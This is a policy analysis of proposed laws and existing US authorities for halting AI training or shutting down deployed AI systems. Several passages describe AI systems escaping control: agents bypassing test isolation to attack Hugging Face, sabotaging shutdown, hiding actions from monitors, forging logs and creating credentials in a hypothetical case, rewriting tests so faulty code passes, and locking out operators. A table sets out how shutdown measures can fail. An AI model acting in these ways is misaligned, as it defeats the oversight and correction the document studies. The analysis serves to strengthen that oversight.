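The bill is weakest in covering models still in their main training run. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 computing operations. Read literally, this means the Secretary could not stop a run planned at 2 × 10^26 operations until it was half finished. The model must also be "made available or used" in commerce, and nobody is using a model in the early weeks of training. The definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has "initiated the training" of such a model, which suggests that the sponsors meant to cover unfinished runs. A court might accept that reading, or it might conclude that "development" refers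 to later work, such as reinforcement learning, on a model that has already passed the threshold. The sponsors could remove the doubt by adding "or is being trained" to the definition of a frontier model.

### The 10^26 threshold

The threshold also excludes some finished models near the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, explained that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on a single model.

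The bill and Anthropic seem to count training in broadly the same way. The bill includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the company's figure also includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. So Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving out that later training.

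The counts could still differ. For example, when a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, the bill does not make clear whether that computing counts towards the small model's total. This omission is significant because training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, can produce powerful abilities with a fraction of the usual computing (JOLT Digest, 2026). *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for resolving such ambiguities so that companies and governments would count in the same way.

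Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the released Claude models, so the Act could still apply to some of them. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic's strongest lines, Mythos and Fable, being above 10^26. The statement also leaves out unreleased models. The strongest of these, from November, scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. Nobody outside the company can tell from these scores whether the Act would cover the unreleased model.

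Under the bill, Commerce could raise the threshold, but lowering it would require a new law. Yet the same section instructs the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". As algorithms improve, a model needs fewer operations to become dangerous, so following those instructions would tend to mean lowering the threshold. Commerce would have to review the threshold at least every two years, but only to decide whether to increase it.

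Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that this threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. McCandlish also said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic deserves some credence on this point because the rule it recommends would likely catch more of its own models. But if algorithms keep improving, 10^25 will also become too high.

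Replacing computing power with another single measure would not solve the problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its main training run. A lower loss generally means a better model, but it doesn't reflect what the model learns later. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902), yet o3 scored much higher on the capability index (149 against 137). A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan wanted to combine loss with tests of the finished model and measures of how much AI was speeding up research.

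The simplest way to fix the emergency power might be to let the Secretary designate a model below the computing threshold based on its tested abilities. The threshold is useful for deciding in advance which companies must file reports, because a company can calculate how much computing it will use before it starts training. That advantage matters less when the Secretary already has evidence that a particular model is dangerous. Under the present text, the Secretary could act against some smaller models, since the rules on modified and derived models refer to "any model", but only after ordering a halt to a larger one.

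### Status and criticism

The bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action in early September. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it that month. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he also hoped to add language on containing AI models after the Hugging Face attack. He had earlier called the bill "not perfect" and only a first step. A rival to the bill's emergency power, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

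Much of the published criticism concerns the bill's predecessor, a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, reported that the draft was heavily criticised for overriding state laws. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that its sweeping limits on state law would make it do more harm than good. The sponsors then narrowed those limits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the new limits target closely related state laws on frontier safety, such as those in California, New York and Illinois. Policy Gradients viewed the FRONTIER Act favourably and called its emergency authority unique.

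Bullock also objected that auditors could find a developer's safeguards inadequate without any clear consequence. The FRONTIER Act fixes this for the worst cases, since a verification organization must now alert an official who can halt the model. The problem remains in less serious cases. A developer must describe what it has done or intends to do about an auditor's recommendations, and can be fined for not filing that description, but the Act does not plainly require it to carry the recommendations out. Commerce might add such a duty by regulation. Without one, the government could see a developer's safeguards deteriorate over several audits and have no strong remedy until the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

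## Switching off running systems, and whether an order could be carried out

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917, deals mainly with AI systems that people already use. It would require large AI companies to keep a working means of shutting their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, the day the FRONTIER Act reached the House. In May, British MPs had proposed a power to close data centres, and in November, California published plans for a state shutdown power. All three proposals raise a practical doubt about whether anyone could stop a dangerous system once an official had signed the order.

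### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet during a test and exploited vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's systems, according to China Daily's *California governor calls for 'kill switch' for AI models* (2026). In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026), the sponsors said their bill would address this incident and the problem behind the June order against Anthropic, for which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

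The bill fits neither case well. Its text dates from 13 July, so the sponsors may have settled the wording before they knew about the attack on Hugging Face.

The bill would cover an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Its operator would also have to offer it to others, for example through an API, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates' revenue. Read strictly, the revenue test would exempt a model released this year, because it earned nothing last year. The sponsors presumably meant revenue from all of a company's large AI systems, but the wording leaves this open. Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after, so it could close the gap. It would probably need to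 revise the $100 million figure too, since the same money buys more computing as chips improve.

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event count:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million;
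- a system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let officials act on a risk, but this bill would let them act only after an incident. They could not use it against a model that was able to break into banks but had not yet been involved in an incident. According to the sponsors, the government acted against Anthropic's models because of their hacking abilities, so the bill would not have given officials a better way to take that action.

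After an incident, though, the power is easy to trigger, because three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. One kind is an AI system pursuing a goal its operator did not intend. Read literally, that includes a coding agent that rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes. The main protection against a shutdown over such a minor incident is a requirement that the action be proportionate to the incident.

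The bill excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) or "other structured testing". Developers need some exclusion, because good tests provoke bad behaviour, and companies would have a reason to test less if that behaviour could lead to a shutdown. But OpenAI was testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face. The government could argue that the attack took place outside the test, since Hugging Face was not part of it and the bill limits red-teaming to work in a controlled environment. "Other structured testing" has no such limit, so OpenAI could reasonably reply that the Secretary had no power to act. The sponsors could fix this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anyone outside the test.

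Homeland Security would have to issue rules on the shutdown capability within 90 days of enactment. Each company would need to be able to stop inference (running the model to produce answers or actions), cut off users' access, suspend a particular account and shut the whole system down. The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an older version. It would have to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. DW explained that a shutdown would involve a number of technical processes rather than a physical switch. The department's voluntary standards for shutting systems down would not be due until 180 days after enactment, so companies might have to obey the rules three months before they saw the guidance.

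The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. A company that received one would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance through an audit, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review.

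The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, which is quicker access to a court than the FRONTIER Act offers against a provisional order. But the AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for ending one, so a company that lost its appeal might have to wait until the Secretary chose to withdraw the order.

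Violating an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and violating the rest of the Act up to $2 million a day, in both cases after notice and a hearing. But if a technical defect causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, the bill treats the violation as if it had not happened. A company whose off switch failed in an emergency because of a software fault could apparently take a month to repair it without paying anything.

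No clause in the bill mentions training. The list of actions the Secretary can order is not exhaustive, so the Secretary might claim the power to stop further training of a model that had caused an incident. But the bill covers only systems that a company makes available to others, which excludes models in their first training run and models used only internally. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Ted Lieu's office, urges AI companies to slow down their race to build technology they cannot control, but this bill would do little to slow that race. Some supporters like the bill for that reason. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compared it to the brakes that let cars go fast, and predicted that developers able to shut down their agents would ship products sooner.

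### A British power over data centres

The British proposal was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, wanted to let the Secretary of State shut down a data centre or an AI system that posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that 11 MPs supported the plan, including John McDonnell of Labour and George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, backed the amendment and later the American bill.

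Data-centre operators would have had to install the equipment needed to comply and hold regular emergency exercises. The exercises may be the most useful part of the proposal. A shutdown procedure can fail for simple reasons, such as night staff being unable to reach the one person with authority to approve it, and a drill is an easy way to find such problems.

After a shutdown, the operator would have to deal with the danger and introduce incident monitoring before it could restart. The government would have to give as much notice as possible, and the operator could challenge the decision in the High Court.

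Closing a data centre stops everything inside it, so this power could stop training as well as systems already in use. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, said the power would help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. A closure would also cut off any hospital or bank that rented computers in the same building. A company that ran copies of its model in other countries could keep serving British users from there, unless the government blocked access separately.

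The government had not endorsed the amendment when Computer Weekly reported on it, and backbenchers' amendments rarely pass without government support.

### California's plans

On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which asked for advice on a kill switch but did not create one. The state's Government Operations Agency had until 16 November to assess the feasibility and likely effectiveness of several changes to the law. One would require a kill switch for frontier models and have an independent verification organization continually check that it worked. Another would place such organizations inside the laboratories to audit them. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that Newsom was reviving a kill-switch idea he had vetoed in 2024.

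California released the recommendations on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presented them as the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. A panel of four experts wrote them, including Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reported that state officials could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Developers of large systems would have to show that they could shut their models down in an emergency.

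Waiting for a refusal makes sense when the company can fix the problem itself. But a company can delay without refusing, by promising a repair while the system keeps running, so the law would need a short deadline after which inaction counts as refusal.

California's plan would involve the state in training much more than the AI Kill Switch Act would. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) describes independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Companies would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. The cap could restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model. The legislature will have to decide, when it writes a bill, whether the emergency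 shutdown power would also cover training runs.

The panel also tried to improve the information officials would act on. It wanted companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. The AI Kill Switch Act would also allow 15 days. The panel suggested that state officials, rather than the companies, might choose each model's auditor. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories.

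The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### Cutting the power

A shutdown order normally depends on the developer's own controls, and developers are still building them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) noted that a strong AI system runs across many computers, so it can't be shut down by unplugging one machine. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has been working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the delay while staff decide what to do. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article attacking the American bill, opens with a scenario in which an AI has changed the passwords on its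 own servers and locked its operators out. A switch that worked through those servers would then be useless. People often assume that the authorities could cut off the electricity instead.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, examined this assumption for the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University. They concluded that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its power fast enough. They put cutting power last among six responses because it is the least precise and costs the most.

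| Response | Who would act | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Cut network access and cancel credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The system holds accounts that no human knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
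| Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, does not respond or has lost control; a court order takes time |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges, the building's operator | Officials miss one of the connections or lack clear authority |
| Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

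In an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues were more interested in a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that investigators can identify. In their example, a developer licenses a closed frontier model to a medium-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented space in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments that it describes as consulting fees. It creates new credentials for itself and gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer cannot switch the agent off because the licence gives it no control over the adapted model or the hardware.

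The AI Kill Switch Act would not help much here. An order to the developer would achieve nothing. The firm using the agent would probably earn less than $500 million from it and might not offer it to anyone else, so the Act would not cover the firm. The British approach suits this case better, because the Secretary of State could go straight to the data centre.

The white paper lists five ways an order to cut power could fail, including trouble finding the agent, backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Finding the agent is hard because running a model takes far less computing than training it, so many more buildings could house a rogue agent than could have trained it. These buildings are also smaller and less conspicuous.

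Backup power is the obstacle with the best evidence. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres kept running after losing their grid connection. Two incidents in Virginia fit that description. In July 2024 a voltage fluctuation caused 60 data centres to disconnect at once, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. In February 2025 a high-voltage line malfunctioned and about 40 data centres switched to backup power, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by MishTalk, which puts the number in the 2024 incident at about 70.

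These incidents also show that a sudden disconnection can endanger everyone else on the grid. The 2024 incident left a surplus of 1,500 megawatts, and grid operators had to make emergency adjustments. If the government wanted to disconnect many data centres at once, it would have to warn the grid operators first, which would take time and might reveal the plan.

US officials have already asked data centres to leave the grid for another reason. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on their backup generators so that residents could use more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). This worked as a way to save grid power because the computers could stay on.

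Some new data centres will hardly need the grid. *Buying Time, Burning Gas* (Fowlie, 2026) cites figures from the research firm Cleanview showing that off-grid generators with a capacity of about 2 gigawatts already power American data centres, and that companies have announced or planned another 90 gigawatts. AI companies are paying extra for off-grid power to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. They may not build all of the planned capacity, because local opposition and doubts about reliability threaten some of the largest of the 59 data centres with such plans (Axios, *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*, 2026). To stop a site with its own turbines, officials would have to cut off the fuel or send someone inside.

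*Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (Heatmap News, 2026) explains that power grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial customer whose computers are endangering people thousands of miles away. The government could probably get a court order eventually, but by then the AI agent might have copied itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move to new computers faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

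They also complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. This seems a fair criticism of Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, which covers findings and hearings in much more detail than the means of stopping a model. It is less fair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to build a shutdown mechanism and inspectors to check it, or to the British amendment, which includes regular drills. But these measures deal with the middle of the table, where a developer or data-centre operator is still in control. If a company's switch did not work, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the government fine or sue the company, but neither would stop the system.

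### Confirming that training has stopped

A training run is in some ways easier to halt than a system already in use. Its size makes it hard to hide, and customers do not depend on it from one minute to the next. The developer usually controls the run and could end it within minutes, but proving to outsiders that it has done so is difficult.

Officials would first need to know where the developer's chips are. Developers rent much of their computing from cloud companies, so a register of data centres would have to list major tenants as well as owners, and stay up to date. The Center for AI Policy proposed its chip registry partly for this purpose. A government could get some of the same information by requiring applicants for very large grid connections to disclose what the site is for and who will use it, but this would miss sites that generate their own power. A register limited to the largest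 sites would also become less useful as algorithms improve, because developers could train equally capable models with fewer chips or in less time.

Inspectors could not confirm that a particular training run had ended from a site's electricity use alone. A company ordered to stop training might still be allowed to serve its customers, and if it moved the idle chips to that work, the site could use about as much electricity as before. Inspectors would have to examine records of which jobs ran on which chips and compare them with records from someone other than the developer, such as the cloud provider.

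The main training run is fairly easy to recognise in such records, because thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange data about it. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because much of its computing goes into running the model on tasks, as it does when customers use the model. An order that stopped only reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's August pause did, would therefore depend more on the company's honesty or on inspectors with access to its software.

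Preventing a restart takes longer than switching a system off. The company still has its checkpoints, and an engineer could copy one to another data centre and resume training there. Deleting them would make this harder, but it would also destroy evidence that investigators need and work that the company may be entitled to resume. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve the weights, but not to restrict access to them. An order to stop training could go further and have an outside body hold the files, or at least log everyone who opens them. Neither measure would help if the company had kept a secret copy.

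Under the Act, inspectors check a company after it confirms that it has obeyed, and no clause requires them to return. One inspection might be enough for a public chatbot, because users would notice if it came back, but almost nobody outside the company would notice if a training run restarted a week later. Officials would need repeated inspections and insiders willing to report a violation. California's panel recommended extending the state's protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees, who may include people who maintain the computers.

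A company might also continue a run on rented chips abroad, because inspectors would have no right to enter a data centre in another country unless that country agreed. Even at home, a government would need trained inspectors before the emergency began. California's order gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 just to publish the criteria that verification organizations must meet and the procedures for applying.

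## What existing US law allows, and what the Constitution forbids

The federal bills described so far would all create new powers. Without one of them, a President who wanted to stop a training run would have to rely on a statute that Congress wrote for some other purpose. Declaring an emergency is not enough by itself. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because no statute had given him that power.

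The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* considered whether federal officials could track and license frontier AI under existing laws. Its short answer was no, but four of the laws it covered could conceivably support some kind of halt order.

| Law | Who must find or declare what | What it permits | Could it stop a domestic training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
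| Defense Production Act | The President decides that an order would promote the national defence | Demanding information, putting government contracts first, allocating materials and services | In theory, by diverting chips to other work |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | The President declares a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad | Investigating, regulating or prohibiting transactions that involve a foreign interest | No, if the run is purely domestic |
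| Export Administration Regulations | The Commerce Department lists a technology, or tells a company that it needs a licence | Blocking transfers to other countries and to foreign nationals in the US | Only indirectly, by locking out foreign staff |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | The President proclaims a war or national emergency and considers the step necessary for security | Closing or taking over certain devices that emit radio waves | Only if courts accept that a data centre is such a device |

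### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to secure supplies for the Korean War. In AI, the government has so far used it mainly to demand information. In 2023, President Biden used it to require developers of powerful models to report on their training, security and safety tests, in an order that President Trump later revoked. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argued that even this went too far, because the Act is meant to increase the supply of goods. The Institute for Law & AI thought the main legal objections were dubious, but agreed that an indefinite duty to report was unusual. Even if such a duty is lawful, it does not stop a company from continuing a training run.

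To stop the run, the President would need to use Title I of the Act, which lets the government put its own contracts ahead of private ones and allocate materials, services and facilities. According to the Institute, the government could reserve chips for companies that met its safety requirements, or order a company that did not to give priority to other work. For example, it might order so much computing from a cloud provider that none was left for the run. But it would have to pay for that computing, and the run could resume once the government's work was finished.

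The findings required by the Defense Production Act are poorly suited to halting AI training. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. AI chips may well be scarce, but the reason for a halt would be that a model is dangerous, so a developer could argue that the finding was a pretext. No administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used priority orders to get masks and ventilators made faster. The Act once allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

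The Act would be more useful for a voluntary pause. Section 708 lets the President approve agreements between competitors, which gives the companies a defence against antitrust suits. The Institute thought such agreements could include a pause or a set pace for increasing the size of training runs. The defence could remove one obstacle to the joint pause that Sam Altman raised with OpenAI's staff in September.

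Section 708 is also one of the few parts of the Act with no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. The rest lapsed in October and November 2025 and will expire again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts, a date given in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding law that took effect in September. A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a five-year extension that would restrict the priority power to declared emergencies and disasters. If the extension passes, a President would have to declare an emergency before using Title I against a developer.

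### Foreign threats and foreign nationals

IEEPA is the emergency law presidents use most, mainly for sanctions. The President must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from outside the United States and declare a national emergency. The government may then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Institute suggested that the government could use IEEPA to require American laboratories to pass safety evaluations before selling AI services abroad. Even this use is uncertain, because IEEPA exempts "informational materials" and no court has settled whether a model's weights count.

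In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the President's power to "regulate" importation. The majority replied that taxing is not among the nine kinds of action the law lists, and that Congress names tariffs expressly when it wants a President to impose them.

The ruling leaves the power to prohibit intact, since "prohibit" is one of the nine verbs. The government could still forbid a foreign company from using an American model. But the Court described the nine verbs as ways of sanctioning foreign actors or controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce. A company that trains a model in Texas, with American money and for its own use, falls into neither group. A model that its developer can no longer control also doesn't look like a threat from abroad, unless a foreign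 government is trying to steal it.

Export controls reach further into a domestic company because they count showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. If the Commerce Department controlled a model's weights, the company would need a licence before an engineer on a temporary visa could work with them, even if the engineer and the weights stayed in California. Without one, a developer with many such engineers would have to move them to other work, and might have to slow or stop the project.

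An order that forbids access by foreign nationals is also hard to apply to customers, because a company that offers a model online usually knows a user's email address and payment card but not the user's nationality. The company must either check everyone's citizenship or shut the service down for everyone, including Americans. An order that formally restricts only exports can therefore halt deployment, as happened in the June 2026 case. Such an order would affect a training run much less, because the American staff could continue working.

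The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, without the usual public consultation, by sending it an "is informed" letter. Nvidia received one in August 2022 that restricted sales of certain chips to China and Russia. The biggest gap is that the rules generally do not cover published software, so they are of little use once a developer has released a model's weights to the public.

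### Section 606(c)

Of the four laws, only section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 might let a President close a data centre outright. It covers radio stations, as well as any device that can emit electromagnetic radiation within a very wide range of frequencies and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Computers emit such radiation, so the Institute thought the definition could arguably include most servers used for AI.

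This reading depends on treating a data center as an aid to navigation. Congress was worried about enemy aircraft navigating by American radio signals, and nothing suggests that it meant to cover computing. No President has used the section against a computer, and the Institute considered it unlikely that one would.

### Emergencies that outlast their cause

IEEPA and section 606(c) both depend on a declaration under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which Congress passed to limit emergency powers. A declared emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it. Congress also kept the right to end one by a simple majority of both chambers, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that it could not do this without the President's signature, so Congress now needs two-thirds of both chambers to overcome a veto. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* recounts that both chambers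 voted in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and that he vetoed the resolution.

The number of national emergencies in force keeps growing. The Congressional Research Service counted 30 in February 2019 (Aftergood, 2019). Little (2025) put the number at around 40 when Trump returned to office in January 2025, and The Preamble later counted 48. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Iran was holding American diplomats hostage. Iran released them in January 1981, but every President since has renewed the emergency.

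The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) makes it possible to check how emergencies end. Presidents declared 33 of them between November 1979 and 14 September 2001. By June 2026:

- nine were still in force, the youngest of them almost 25 years old;
- presidents had revoked 22, in some cases only to replace them with a new emergency on the same subject;
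- one, from 1980, had apparently never been either renewed or ended;
- one, concerning Russian uranium, had expired because nobody renewed it.

Even the uranium case is barely an exception, because President Obama had already declared a new emergency that protected the same property. In practice, these emergencies have ended when a President chose to end them, and the one-year limit has had little effect.

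This record is a reason to doubt that automatic lapse would keep a halt power in check, though the comparison is imperfect. Most of these emergencies support sanctions on foreigners, and a President loses little by renewing them. A halted AI company would have lawyers, investors and customers pressing for the halt to end. Renewal would also be harder under the FRONTIER Act than under the National Emergencies Act, where the President only has to publish a notice and inform Congress.

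A power to halt AI work should have its own trigger, which a court can compare with the evidence, and should not be available whenever a national emergency is in force. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) points out that courts often refuse to review an emergency declaration, and that nearly 100 statutory powers require only a declaration. Diamond works at an environmental law centre and is a critic of the Trump administration, which used a declared energy shortage to keep coal plants open while obstructing wind farms. By Diamond's count, Trump issued about as many emergency orders outside IEEPA in one year as any recent predecessor did in a whole presidency.

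### Whether Congress has clearly authorised a halt

A developer halted under one of these older laws would probably argue first that Congress never gave the President such a power. In the tariff case, Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices relied on a version of this argument called the major questions doctrine, which the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill had tried to counter. They noted that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half-century, and they rejected any exception for emergency laws. The same reasoning would count heavily against using section 606(c) to halt a developer, and against using Title I to suppress an industry instead of supplying one.

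The other three justices in the majority thought the doctrine unnecessary because an ordinary reading of the statute gave the same answer. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concluded that the doctrine now looks more tenuous. A weaker doctrine would do little to help a government trying to stretch an old statute, because all six justices looked for the power in the statute's text. The Court might be more lenient about an order against one dangerous model than about tariffs that had raised more than $200 billion, but officials could not count on it.

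A new statute largely removes this problem if it names the acts that officials may stop, as the FRONTIER Act does. But a Court that reads statutory lists this closely might well take the past tense of "was trained" literally, which would exclude unfinished models. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) also concludes that strong controls need new legislation, and warns that agencies may write rules too slowly to keep up with AI. Congress could avoid some of that delay by putting the trigger and the procedure in the statute, as Section 8 does.

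### Whether training is speech

Even a clear statute has to respect the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish his encryption program, Snuffle, and discuss it at academic conferences. The courts that heard his case agreed that the licence rule was an unlawful prior restraint, but the appeals court limited its ruling to source code, which programmers read, and did not protect the machine-readable version. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open.

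Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which people cannot read. If so, a developer would have a weak free-speech claim against a halt on training. The order would stop chips from adjusting weights, but the company's researchers could still publish papers and criticise the government. The developer could reply that choosing what a model learns is an editorial decision, like choosing what to print. An order that applied regardless of the model's output would have a good chance of surviving that argument, unlike one that officials issued because they disliked the model's political answers.

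The First Amendment claim is stronger against a halt to deployment, because people use models to write, and Mark and Scher think the Amendment probably protects the resulting text. They still expect courts to allow a system that requires approval before release, provided it has adequate procedural safeguards. In older film censorship cases, the Supreme Court required the censor to act quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act delays court review, so it does not clearly meet that standard. If judges treated a deployment order as a restraint on speech, the delay could be a serious problem for the Act.

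An order banning the publication of research would face the hardest constitutional test, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A statute is therefore legally safer if it covers the running of computers and expressly exempts papers, lectures and discussion, even though a published method could help someone else train the same model.

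### Hearings and compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the federal government takes away liberty or property. Normally this means notice and a hearing first, but courts allow exceptions for urgent dangers. In 1908 the Supreme Court upheld Chicago's power to seize and destroy food that inspectors considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. An AI developer could lose far more in a few weeks than the poultry warehouse in that case, so a court might insist on a faster hearing than the FRONTIER Act guarantees.

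Mark and Scher consider due process a minor risk for a licensing system, but advise regulators to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. This is more important for a halt order than for a licence, because a company halted halfway through a lawful run has already spent money on it, while one refused permission before training has lost little.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. A developer would have a good claim to compensation if the government seized its weights or chips, as the Center for AI Policy's bills would have allowed, but a much weaker claim if it only had to stop work. In 1942 the government ordered nonessential gold mines to close to free miners and equipment for work more important to the war. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing because it had not taken possession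 of the mines. In 2002 the Court also held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

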